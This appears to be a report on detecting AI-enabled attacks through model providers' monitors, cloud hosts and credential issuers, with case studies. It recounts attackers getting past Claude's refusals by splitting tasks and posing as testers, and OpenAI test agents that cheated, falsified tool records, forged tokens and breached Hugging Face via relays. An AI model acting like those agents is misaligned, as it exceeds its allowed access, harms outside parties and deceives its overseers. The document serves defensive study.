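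Reasoning monitors check an agent's chain of thought and actions for signs of deception, cheating or attempts to get around a safeguard. They can catch an agent that plans to use someone else's account before it tries the password. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something concerning. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, and if staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. All of this depends on models writing down their plans, and AISI reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, partly because they increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

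Account-level analysis covers many requests, days and customers. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators start from automated alerts, tips from partners and public information, then try to work out who is behind the accounts. They also need a way to decide which accounts deserve attention. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and gave each a risk score from 0 to 100. The score adds together the threat the person poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact.

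Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, which works badly for staging. Suppose each factor is scored from 0 to 1. Someone with clear malicious intent (0.9) has used a model to write working malware (0.8), but there is no sign of a victim yet (0). Multiplying the scores gives 0, so the account appears harmless, while adding them gives 1.7 out of 3, enough to prompt a review.

### Preparation that shows up early

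Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69 percent) had used Claude to develop tools for an attack. MITRE classifies this as Resource Development, the stage that mostly happens where the eventual victim can't observe it. Only 54 accounts (6.5 percent) had used Claude to move between machines inside a network.

These figures cover only accounts that Anthropic caught and could describe in enough detail to classify, and a request for malware may be easier to recognise than a request to log in to the next server. Between the first and second halves of the year, tool development fell by 12 percent, while searches for user accounts on a target system rose by 8.9 percent.

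A Russian-speaking espionage group described in Anthropic's September 2026 report left a record of much of its preparation on Anthropic's servers. Anthropic links the group to the state hackers known as Midnight Blizzard. The group used AI to research and register domain names, set up servers for phishing emails and rebuild its malware whenever security software recognised it. It also broke into at least three companies that run hotel wifi and changed their address records so that guests' connections went to its own servers. Anthropic could connect an order for a domain or server with the phishing campaign it was for, while the company selling it might have noticed nothing odd.

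Anthropic did not disrupt the group in time to prevent serious harm. The group had already stolen more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority, among much else. Anthropic says it may see a propaganda campaign "while the operation is still being built", but most of the hacking groups in the same report already had victims.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

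In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a handful of cases. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

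The group had built software that split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a system or checking a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate on its own. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing defences. This got them past Claude's refusals for long enough to launch the campaign, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

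Over the next ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. Anthropic gives no date for the group's first request, so outsiders cannot calculate how much of the preparation it missed.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, judging by the number, pace and pattern of requests. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and breaking in, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The company originally gave the peak rate there as thousands of requests per second, but corrected it a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second.

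The percentage leaves out the work of building the software. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said people had built it and called that the hardest part. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without the software. Operators also had to check Claude's results, because Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes reported passwords that didn't work.

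Many security researchers were unimpressed. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise and that the techniques were all "off-the-shelf things which have existing detections". Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately. But other organisations couldn't check whether they had been victims, as Murray pointed out in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025). The group's addresses may well have been too old to be worth blocking by November, but a company can still search its September logs for them.

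Others doubted how much the AI had contributed. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, said it was unclear which tasks the model had accelerated. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than other people, according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

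The break-ins of 2026 have largely settled the point Tentler raised. Easterly's question about this campaign is still open because Anthropic has not released the logs that contain the evidence. Anthropic has moved somewhat closer to Beaumont's position by including network addresses and domains for several cases in its September 2026 report.

Guru and colleagues later gave this group the maximum risk score of 100, although it had used only 30 of MITRE's techniques, about the same number as dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts had used more. The difference was in how the group's software connected the steps, which a provider can't see by checking one request at a time. The timing of requests also helped with attribution, because the operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday.

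### When the account is the stepping stone

Knowing when a customer works is less helpful if the customer is somebody else. Software usually calls a model with an API key, a credential that identifies the account to bill. Anthropic points out that a thief who steals one gets something to sell, computing power at another person's expense, and cover, because the activity appears under the owner's name. Anthropic's cases from December 2025 to August 2026 include several kinds of borrowed access:

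| Who used it | Where the access came from | Purpose | Trace at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lone French-speaking activist | Keys that customers had left exposed in public software packages | A month of attacks on political parties, media and their suppliers | Hacking requests mixed with the owners' normal work |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | A key stolen during a break-in | About three weeks of attacks on other organisations | The victim's key doing the attackers' work |
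| A Russian-speaking criminal group | Keys taken from an AI company's testing system | Further attacks on that company and others | A switch from the group's own keys to the victim's |
| Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer | 5,380 fraudulent accounts run by a proxy service | Answering its own customers' requests and collecting training data | Almost 300,000 relayed requests in ten days |

The activist got inside at least 14 of the 42 organisations that Anthropic counted as targets. This person worked alone and had enough stolen keys not to need an account.

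A stolen key doesn't hide the content of the requests, so classifiers can still work. It mainly weakens account-level analysis, because the name and payment history belong to an innocent customer. A sudden change in how the key is used may still stand out. A scan of government networks should raise an alarm if the key belongs to a shop that has always used it to write product descriptions, but it might look like normal work if the key belongs to a security company. Cancelling the key also interrupts the victim's business, although most victims would presumably want it cancelled.

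Resellers make the chain longer. Some sell real access through accounts opened with false identities or stolen cards. Others also cheat their customers. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap access to Claude, secretly sent requests to a different model, and stole customers' Anthropic credentials to sell to other resellers.

Anthropic says that in the Moonshot case, users thought they were using Moonshot's own model, Kimi. Anthropic could read what they wrote, including surveillance records it believes came from someone linked to the Chinese military, but the account details led to a proxy service. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and is the only source for these claims.

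The market resembles the one for home internet connections, where a supplier that loses its devices can buy capacity elsewhere. Anthropic says that when it banned one pool of accounts used by Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, and that some accounts also carried requests from two other Chinese companies. Anthropic now tries to trace whole networks to the organisation behind them, and can require users it finds suspicious to prove their identity. That should make fake accounts more expensive, but it does less to stop someone using a key stolen from a genuine customer.

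### What OpenAI's tests with hindsight can establish

OpenAI used records of the Hugging Face attack to check whether its current safeguards would have caught it. The agents ran without the classifiers, instructions and auto-review that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI monitored the reasoning of its internal coding agents, but had paid less attention to research work like this.

In preliminary experiments, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record OpenAI tested. This is fairly good evidence that the actions looked dangerous. But OpenAI doesn't say how many records it tested or how often auto-review would have stopped harmless work. The rate of false alarms matters because a reviewer that flagged everything would also catch the dangerous actions. Catching most of them may be enough if the first alarm stops the agent, but an agent that can try something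 else may find an action that auto-review misses.

A second result is less informative. OpenAI says its product classifiers would have flagged the models' answers on ExploitGym as unsafe. But ExploitGym is a hacking test, so a hacking filter should flag even an agent doing exactly what OpenAI asked, and it would have prevented the attack by blocking the test itself.

OpenAI's strongest claim concerns the reasoning monitor, which it says would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, partly because there were so many chances to notice. Suppose a monitor recognised only 5 percent of the agents using the message board. Among the first 53, it would still have caught at least one with a probability of

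1 − 0.95⁵³ ≈ 0.93.

This assumes that misses are independent. Agents running on the same model may reason similarly, so a monitor that misses one could miss many. Still, these agents wrote openly about the board and about cheating.

But OpenAI ran both tests after it knew what had happened. It says hindsight made it better at finding this kind of behaviour in old records. It doesn't give the monitor's false alarm rate, which matters when tens of thousands of agents are taking a hacking test and their reasoning is full of attacks. Wijk and colleagues' investigation can't settle the question because it didn't cover how effective the safeguards were.

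Even with "more than a day" of warning, it might also have been too late for others. The agents took over the application on Modal and began using the Organization 1 account on 9 July, two days before they got into Hugging Face. A page sent on 10 July would have fit OpenAI's description but come after both events.

Paging staff would not have stopped the test by itself either. Responders had found the message board on 27 June and let the test continue. The new rule that staff should pause work they can't clear within 30 minutes may therefore help more than the extra day gained from the monitor. OpenAI is also working on a way to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page.

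Any monitor needs accurate records, but the two investigations' findings about the records are hard to reconcile. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsified tool records in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated, while OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both could be right if the monitors read a different log from the transcripts OpenAI handed over, but the published accounts don't establish this.

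The disagreement matters most for a monitor that reads only actions. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents showed no interest in altering their reasoning, and OpenAI says the agents discussed their attempts to deceive very explicitly. A monitor that read both the actions and the reasoning would have had a good chance of noticing those attempts. A company can also compare the agent's record with logs from machines the agent can't change, such as an independent firewall.

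### Activity the provider can't follow

OpenAI could have monitored its research runs, and now plans to monitor every workload in which a model has tools. Models with published weights are harder to monitor because whoever owns the machine decides whether to keep logs. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found it odd for a Chinese state group to use Claude in 2025 when it could have built something private, and she suspected that the group wanted people to notice. Groups that want secrecy may already be using models that no provider can observe, so the cases that Anthropic and OpenAI publish are a poor guide to how common such attacks are.

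The provider also has a limited view of some paying customers, because businesses with confidential data can arrange for it to keep none of their conversations. It can still check each request as it arrives, but it has no stored history to search for an attack split into innocent-looking requests. In November 2026, Anthropic began a public beta of a system that looks for misuse across many of these customers' requests while the data stays in the customer's own cloud (Kovacs, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, 2026).

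An operation can also use models from several providers. Anthropic describes a network of fake dating apps that used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for the rest. Anthropic shared its findings with those companies. Without that kind of exchange, each company would have seen only its own part of the operation, much like the telephone companies and universities that carried Hess's connections.

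### When the filter stops the defender

Hosted models refused to analyse Hugging Face's records of the July break-in, so the company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days, and Hugging Face did not have to send attack data or stolen credentials to an outside provider.

Hugging Face says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. That is good advice for a company with plenty of graphics processors, but a small organisation may have neither the hardware nor anyone to set it up. The option may also not remain available. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on open-source models.

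To address such refusals, Anthropic runs a Cyber Verification Program, which lets defenders who verify their identity use its models for work that the filters might otherwise block. Defenders should ideally apply before an incident, because a company dealing with a break-in has little time for paperwork.

Verification also makes some accounts more attractive to steal. Anthropic has seen groups try to reach restricted models through AI vendors, outside evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model. Its attempts to reach the model all failed, but a key stolen from a verified defender would be a useful starting point for another, so the provider has to keep checking how customers use their access after approving them.

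## What can cloud and hosting providers see?

An agent running on published weights may never contact the model's developer, but it still needs a machine to run on. If someone rents that machine from a cloud or hosting company, the company knows which account ordered it, how powerful it is and where its traffic goes, but usually knows much less about what the machine is doing.

### The records a host keeps

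Customers of a cloud company create, change and delete machines by sending it requests through a website or from a program. The company logs each administrative action, along with the time and the account, credential and network address behind it. The log might show an account that has run two small servers for years suddenly requesting 20 machines with graphics processors.

Network records list the addresses at both ends of a connection, the time and the amount of data, but not the content. Billing records show what customers have used and how they paid. Hosts also receive abuse reports from outsiders. A company that notices an attack can look up which host owns the source address and complain, and the host can check which customer had that address at the time. These complaints rarely give the host much warning, because someone has to notice the attack first.

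A host owns the hardware, so it could technically inspect much of what its customers run. Normally it doesn't, because customers expect privacy, and many encrypt their files and traffic. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign* shows how this limits GuardDuty, the threat-detection service of Amazon's cloud business. GuardDuty can check network connections and administrative actions from outside a machine, but it can detect which programs are running inside only if the customer turns on an extra feature called Runtime Monitoring. A victim may never have turned it on, in which case GuardDuty can't collect the most direct evidence of misuse.

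One customer's application can also serve as a relay without the platform itself being compromised, as happened at Modal in July 2026. The customer had built the application to run code from anyone on the internet, so running strangers' code would not by itself have looked suspicious.

### How much hardware an agent needs

A relay needs almost no computing power. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered had sent 100 kilobytes through a single relay, that relay would have carried about 1.8 GB over several days. The cheapest rented server could handle that easily.

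Running a model takes far more, mainly because its weights have to fit in the memory of the accelerators, the processors (usually graphics processors) that do most of the calculation. The memory needed for the weights is the number of parameters, or individual weights, multiplied by the space each one takes up. A 16-bit parameter takes two bytes and an 8-bit parameter takes one:

- 27 billion parameters × 2 bytes = 54 GB, which fits on one 80 GB accelerator.
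- 1 trillion parameters × 1 byte = 1,000 GB. Dividing by 80 gives 12.5, so the model needs at least 13 accelerators.

Neither figure includes working memory, which holds the text the model is processing. The smaller model leaves 26 GB for it. The trillion-parameter model would probably need 16 accelerators in practice, since hosts often rent them in servers of eight. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would halve its size to 500 GB, which would fit on seven accelerators, with some loss of quality.

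| What the agent needs | Minimum hardware | What the host could notice |
|---|---|---|
| A relay or a place to leave messages | A fraction of a small server, or a free account | New destinations, and similar amounts of data going in and out |
| A machine to run its actions, with the model elsewhere | One ordinary server | Regular connections to a model provider |
| A 27-billion-parameter model | One 80 GB accelerator | A 54 GB download, and an accelerator on an account that never had one |
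| A trillion-parameter model | 13 accelerators | A very large order, download and bill |

The bill is a weak signal for the smaller model. If an accelerator costs $3 an hour, 13 of them cost $936 a day, which a small company might notice within a week. A single accelerator costs $72 a day, which could go unnoticed until the monthly invoice arrives, after more than $2,000 in charges. At a company that already rents hundreds of accelerators, even 13 more might not stand out.

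An agent using a commercial model can easily hide from the host because it needs only a small server, but the model provider receives its requests. An agent running its own trillion-parameter model avoids the model provider but needs hardware that few customers rent. The hardest agent for defenders to detect is one running a smaller published model on a single accelerator, because no model provider receives its requests and the host sees an ordinary rental. Palisade's chain of self-copying agents used a model of this size.

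### How hosts catch stolen computing power

Cryptocurrency miners provide the best evidence, because they have a simple reason to break into cloud accounts. They earn digital currency by running calculations, and when they use someone else's account, they keep the earnings while the victim pays for the machines.

AWS describes a campaign from November 2025 in which intruders used customers' stolen credentials. Nothing in AWS's own systems had failed. The intruders left a trace at every step:

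| What the intruders did | Trace at AWS |
|---|---|
| Logged in with credentials that had nearly full control of the account | An unfamiliar network and location |
| Checked how many machines the account was allowed to start, and tested their permissions without starting any | Unusual requests in the administrative log |
| Created dozens of clusters, and 14 groups of machines that could each grow to 999 | A burst of new machines |
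| Started mining | Connections to known mining sites, and the mining program itself if Runtime Monitoring was on |
| Protected the machines from deletion | The same change to every machine |
| Created a new user who could send email | The new user and its permissions |

The second row is staging in the strict sense, because the intruders were checking what they could take before taking anything. AWS suggests that customers who don't normally make such test requests treat them as an early warning. The last row shows how a stolen account can become a stepping stone, since AWS thinks the intruders planned to send phishing emails from it.

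Miners were running within ten minutes of the intruders getting in. Someone who took ten minutes to read an alert about the first login and decide what to do would have been too late to prevent the mining, but could still have avoided most of the bill. An automatic rule that freezes large orders from an unfamiliar location would be faster, but it would also block an engineer who needs extra capacity while travelling. Limits on how many machines each account may start seem to have helped contain the damage, because the intruders kept creating machines until they reached those limits.

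AWS says it alerted customers quickly but doesn't say how quickly. It dates the start of the campaign to 2 November, the same day The Hacker News (2025) says Amazon first detected it. The first victims may have gone minutes or most of a day without a warning, and some may have been attacked before AWS detected the campaign.

The intruders put their mining software on Docker Hub, another company's public library of packaged software, on 29 October, four days before AWS detected the campaign. Scanning new uploads for mining programs might have caught the software before most of the break-ins. It was eventually downloaded more than 100,000 times, but that isn't a count of victims, because every new machine in a stolen account may download its own copy. Docker Hub has since removed it.

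AWS engineers recognised the campaign when they found similar techniques in several customers' accounts. A single customer would have seen a strange login and a large bill, with no way of knowing that others had the same problem.

Much of this should carry over to an agent that steals computing power to run a model. The miners sought machines with graphics processors and other AI chips, so an agent looking for hardware would probably make similar checks and orders. But mining software contacts sites that defenders already know, whereas a machine running a model can look like any other machine-learning server. A host would therefore probably get worse results with agents than AWS did with miners.

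### Intruders who create nothing new

Some intruders leave no administrative trace because they take over a machine the customer is already running. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026) found that this kind of entry had become common on Google's platform. In the second half of 2025, intruders got in through flaws in customers' software in 44.5 percent of the incidents counted, and through weak or missing credentials in 27.2 percent. This was the first time software flaws had been the more common route. The figures cover only a subset of the activity Google observed.

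Running a relay or a miner on such a machine involves no new account or order. The host may still notice higher processor use or a connection to an unfamiliar destination, but a relay barely increases processor use, and web servers routinely connect to unfamiliar addresses.

Google saw several miners installed within about 48 hours of one software flaw being made public. It advises customers to apply a temporary block within 24 hours and install the full update within 72. The temporary block matters most here, because a customer who met only the 72-hour deadline could already have a miner running.

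Intruders who attract less attention can keep their access much longer. Google's report also covers break-ins investigated by Mandiant. In one, a group with links to Chinese state hackers went undetected for at least 18 months. An Iran-linked group kept its access to another victim for more than two years. Both groups were stealing data, which uses little computing power, so a high bill was unlikely to expose them.

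In 5 percent of the cloud-related incidents Mandiant handled in that period, intruders hijacked a victim's services to attack others. For example, they put phishing pages on one company's file-sharing site and sent fraudulent text messages through messaging accounts. The true share is probably higher, because companies tend to hire investigators after losing something valuable, and the owner of a stepping stone has often lost very little.

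### Free storage and small applications

Sites that host code, datasets and small applications are useful to an agent because they are often free and many networks allow connections to them. According to the security company Elastic, OpenAI's agents used paste sites, where anyone can post text, and sites that record incoming web requests for developers to inspect, in addition to Hugging Face itself.

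Free accounts leave less of a record than paid ones. They may have no payment details, and the owner of a hijacked account won't see an unexpected bill. However, the host of a public dataset can read its contents, while a cloud company usually can't read a customer's disk. Reading the contents may not help much if they are compressed and encoded, as they often were in July. Elastic considers such material hard to assess without another AI model.

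Access patterns may reveal more than content. A compromised worker that checks a dataset for instructions every five seconds, as one at Hugging Face did, makes 17,280 requests a day. Popular datasets receive far more requests, but a new dataset with one regular visitor is unusual, especially if that visitor is one of the host's own machines. An application that only fetches other websites is also worth checking, although some developers build these for legitimate reasons.

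Elastic's advice for spotting an agent in security records could also help these hosts. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, followed skilled steps with malformed commands, and left encryption keys behind. Elastic recommends using these behaviors to support other evidence, not as a reason to block anyone. That seems right, since a badly written backup script can also repeat actions.

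A service may see too little of the activity to recognise it. OpenAI reports that one agent used a public screenshot service to retrieve data from elsewhere, then read the data from the image. The service's log would show an ordinary request for a picture of a web page.

OpenAI's agents also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts, each at a different outside service. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, they used one account as a relay and one for storage, and only read data in the other two. The services hosting the relay and the storage could find unusual traffic or new files. The other two would need a log of who had read what, and logging every visit to a busy free service can be expensive.

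Hosts can make relays harder to build by restricting what applications can do. Modal advises customers to require a login for anything on the public internet, accept connections only from approved addresses and limit outgoing connections. It says applications are never open to everyone by default, so its customer must have chosen that setting. A free host could block outgoing connections from every new application, which would stop most simple relays but also break applications that fetch weather reports or train times. Letting new applications contact only a short list of approved sites would be a reasonable compromise.

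### Checking who rents the machines

A host can also check its customers' identities before renting them anything. In January 2021, a US executive order directed the Commerce Department to propose such checks because foreign hackers were using rented American servers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the checks in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

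The proposal would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers. According to the National Law Review, they would have had to collect information including names, addresses, means of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the network addresses customers used to manage their accounts. They would also have had to identify anyone who owned at least 25 percent of a customer or exercised substantial control over it. A separate part concerned foreign customers training large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

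Identity checks make the most sense for large rentals. Few customers need 13 accelerators, and someone spending almost $1,000 a day can probably spare half an hour for paperwork. For a small server, that half hour could cost more than a month's rent. Checks would also make it harder for a banned customer to return under another name, and an agent without help would have no identity documents. Even a minor requirement can slow an agent down, as Mythos 5's search for a phone number showed, but the agent may move on to a company that doesn't check.

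The most serious objection to identity checks, as with those by model providers, is that a stolen account passes them. The mining victims at AWS were genuine customers, so verifying their identities again would not have revealed the theft. Checking the identity of Modal's customer would not have helped either, because the agents didn't need an account to use the application. Identity checks work against people who open accounts under false names, such as those renting servers as entry points to covert networks, but do little against people who break into existing accounts.

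For similar reasons, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) argued that programmes to deter abuse would work better than identity checks. The AWS case supports this for stolen accounts, because AWS caught the miners by their behaviour. But a host that only monitors behaviour has to catch the same person again each time they open a new account, so the two measures work better together.

Cloud companies had other complaints. *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024), from the hosting trade group i2Coalition, called the scope too broad and said there was little evidence that the checks would work. According to Akin's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*, some companies warned that honest AI developers would move to providers outside the United States to avoid the checks. If they did, American investigators could lose access to records they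 can obtain now.

Customers would lose some privacy as well. A journalist or dissident abroad may have good reasons not to give an American company their name, address and login locations. Thieves would also target the stored information, and stolen identity documents could help them pass the same checks elsewhere. Restricting the checks to large rentals would spare most of these people, but would also exempt almost every relay.

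The Department of Commerce appears not to have issued a final rule, though the law firm Akin expected one. The proposal had not taken effect as of March 2025, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The department's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* does not list it among the export bureau's three main planned actions for fiscal 2026.

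A different rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and requires data centres outside the United States to investigate who owns and controls their customers. Its main purpose is to stop companies based in China and certain other countries from renting large amounts of American computing technology that they can't buy without a licence. The Commerce Department mentions cyber-espionage as a possible use of that computing power, but the rule isn't designed to find hackers or escaped agents.

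The rule's threshold is far too high to cover the GPUs needed for a trillion-parameter model. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the licence requirement starts above a combined score of 12 million for "total processing performance", a measure based on a chip's speed and the length of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a common 80 GB accelerator, scores about 15,800, so it takes roughly 760 of them to reach the threshold. The 13 needed for a trillion-parameter model are less than 2 percent of that.

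## What can identity providers and credential issuers see?

A host that checks a customer's identity usually does so once, when the account opens. An identity provider makes a decision every time someone logs in or an application asks for access, so it has more chances to notice that someone other than the owner is using an account. Many other services also issue credentials, such as the tokens that GitHub and Hugging Face give users so that their programs can reach their files. An issuer can also cancel a stolen credential, which stops the thief from using it without anyone having to find the thief's machine.

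### How a token works

A token is a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. Suppose a company wants the chatbot on its website to look up support cases in an online database. It would probably use OAuth, an open standard that, as Microsoft (2024) explains, lets applications reach data within permissions set by a user. The process is roughly as follows:

1. **Issue.** An administrator logs in to the database service, usually with a password and a second factor, and approves the chatbot's request. The service gives the chatbot a token.
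2. **Scope.** The token comes with a list of permissions. It might allow the chatbot to read support cases but not delete them.
3. **Use.** The chatbot sends the token with each request, and the service checks that it is genuine, still in date and broad enough for that request.
4. **Expiry.** An access token often lasts about an hour. The chatbot then presents a longer-lived refresh token and gets a new access token without involving the administrator.
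5. **Revocation.** The issuer can cancel both tokens early. This takes effect at once if the service asks the issuer about every request. Some services only check the issuer's digital signature, which is faster, but a cancelled access token may then keep working until it expires.

Many API keys are simpler. They have no expiry date and can do anything the account can.

Most tokens work for whoever holds them. The service issues the token after login, so a thief who copies it can use it without entering a password or second factor. The log then shows the right account making a permitted request.

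A thief with the issuer's signing key can make tokens instead of stealing them. OpenAI's agents took the key that Artifactory used and made their own administrator tokens. Agents that found the key later could do the same, so, as OpenAI notes, they didn't need to keep a program running on the target. Cancelling such tokens one by one achieves little, so the issuer has to replace the key. A valid token that the issuer has no record of creating may indicate this kind of forgery.

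### What can give a thief away

| Sign | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| First use from a new network | A chatbot's token arrives from a server its maker doesn't run | The maker has moved to new servers |
| A new kind of action | An application that looked up single cases exports all of them | Somebody is making a backup |
| Many accounts used in one pattern | One address tries the tokens of unrelated users | The users share an office network |
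| Requests for further credentials | An account creates new applications or reads stored passwords | An administrator is setting up a service |
| Use of a decoy credential | Someone tries a key that opens nothing | A security scanner is testing every key it finds |

A new network is a better clue with software than with people, because a chatbot's maker can usually list the servers it runs on.

Combining signs reduces false alarms. For example, Microsoft offers an alert for applications that start requesting much more email within a few days of receiving new credentials. Both events are common, but the combination is worth investigating. Requests involving identities set off the alert that led OpenAI to stop its hacking tests on 19 July 2026.

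A defender can leave a realistic decoy credential where an intruder might look, such as a settings file on an internal server, and get an alarm when someone tries it. Stoll's fake military files worked in a similar way. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use a decoy credential, so decoys should raise far fewer false alarms than traffic matching.

The more keys an intruder tries, the more likely a decoy key is to raise an alarm. If one of the *n* keys in a file is a decoy, an intruder who tries *k* of them at random hits it with probability *k*/*n*. Trying five of 15 keys gives a one in three chance of an alarm, and trying all 15 makes it certain. Thorough agents may be unusually easy to catch this way. For example, the agent that found 14 Hugging Face tokens in July confirmed that their accounts had write access before it shared them.

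Decoy credentials are less useful on public pages because security companies and researchers also test the credentials they find there. Decoys also don't detect an intruder who already has a working credential and doesn't look for more. OpenAI has announced that it is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research systems, but its report doesn't describe them.

### Midnight Blizzard at Microsoft

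Microsoft runs one of the most widely used identity services. In January 2024 it disclosed that the hacking group Midnight Blizzard had been reading Microsoft's corporate email. The US and UK governments identify the group as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

The group began by guessing passwords for a few accounts, trying each only a few times and sending the attempts through residential proxies. One guess opened an old test account with no second factor. From there the group took over an old test application that still had high-level access to Microsoft's corporate systems. It created more applications and a new user account to approve them, then used the old application to give the new ones permission to open mailboxes.

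Such permissions belong to the application, so it can read mail without anyone logging in. They can also outlast the account the intruder started from. Changing the test account's password would not have been enough to shut the group out.

Almost every step left a record in systems that Microsoft controlled: a login from an unfamiliar address, new applications, a new user and a powerful new permission. These records all predate the group's reading of any mail, but Microsoft found the intrusion on 12 January by reviewing logs of requests to its mail system, which record the theft itself. Enigma Software Group's *'Midnight Blizzard' Cyberattacks Uncovered* dates the attack to late November 2023, so the group probably went undetected for six or seven weeks. Dark Reading's *Microsoft Shares New Guidance in Wake of 'Midnight Blizzard' Cyberattack* also says the intruders stayed for weeks.

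The proxies defeated address blocklists, but Microsoft says they tend to trigger its identity alerts because their locations and variety of addresses don't fit the real user's habits. That is plausible for an employee who logs in every day. An old test account may have had too little normal activity for anything to look unusual, and Microsoft doesn't say in its guidance whether any alert went off in its own case.

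Microsoft says its current rules would require a second factor if the same team set up the test system today. Removing the old application's access to corporate systems would also have blocked the route the group took, without requiring any detection.

### One chatbot, hundreds of customers

Salesloft sells software for sales teams, including Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites. Many companies using Drift had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. In August 2025 an intruder used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from those records. Google knew of more than 700 organisations that might be affected, according to The Hacker News (2025).

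Months earlier, between March and June, the intruder had been in Salesloft's GitHub account, according to a Mandiant investigation summarised in Salesloft's *Trust Center*. The intruder copied code, added a guest user and later got into Drift's systems on AWS, where the customers' tokens were. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a detailed record of what followed.

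| Date in 2025 | Event | Who could have a record |
|---|---|---|
| March to June | The intruder uses Salesloft's GitHub account | Salesloft |
| 9 August | Tests a token for Cloudflare's own service, which turns out to be invalid | Cloudflare, as the issuer |
| 12 August | Enters Cloudflare's Salesforce records with a stolen Drift credential | Salesforce and Cloudflare |
| 13 to 16 August | Lists and counts the records | Salesforce and Cloudflare |
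| 17 August | Copies the text of support cases in just over three minutes, then deletes the export job | Salesforce and Cloudflare |
| 20 August | Salesloft and Salesforce cancel all active Drift tokens for Salesforce | Salesloft and Salesforce |
| 23 August | Salesforce and Salesloft notify Cloudflare | All three |

Cloudflare had about eight days to detect the intruder between the failed test and the theft, but a single invalid token was unlikely to raise concern. The login on 12 August was a much better opportunity. Salesloft later told its partners that genuine Drift traffic came only from a known set of addresses, so any successful login with a Drift token from another address was suspect. A rule allowing only those addresses could have blocked the intruder four and a half days before the export. The rule would have needed the exact addresses, because the intruder and Drift both used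 AWS.

Like AWS with the miners, Salesforce was better placed than any single customer to notice the same few addresses using the Drift tokens of many unrelated companies. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists both addresses that Cloudflare recorded among its indicators for the whole campaign. Neither Cloudflare nor Google explains what first exposed the theft.

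The intruder took Cloudflare's data three days before the tokens were cancelled, and the data contained more credentials. Larsen and colleagues believe these were the intruder's main aim, since the intruder searched the stolen records for passwords and for keys to AWS and Snowflake, a data storage service. The theft was therefore also staging for others. Cloudflare searched the same records and found 104 of its own tokens, which customers had pasted into support requests. Because Cloudflare had issued these tokens, it could replace them all itself, and it found no suspicious use of them. Customers who had pasted in a password for another service had to change it themselves.

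### Finding leaked credentials before an intruder does

Owners publish many credentials by accident, so an agent can find them without stealing them. Issuers can look for them too, and can cancel them before any agent starts looking. Tokens often begin with a recognisable prefix, so a program can scan public code and web pages for it. When the scan finds a token, the issuer checks whether it is live, cancels it and tells the owner.

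GitGuardian, which sells tools for detecting leaked credentials, counted 28.65 million new ones in public GitHub code in 2025, 34 percent more than in 2024 (*The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026*, 2026). About 1.3 million of them were for AI services.

GitGuardian also retests old leaks. Of the credentials it had confirmed as working in 2022, nearly 70 percent still worked in January 2025 and just over 64 percent in January 2026. At that rate of decline, half of the remaining ones would still work seven years from now. GitGuardian's figures for later years are 66 percent for 2023, 70 percent for 2024 and 77 percent for 2025.

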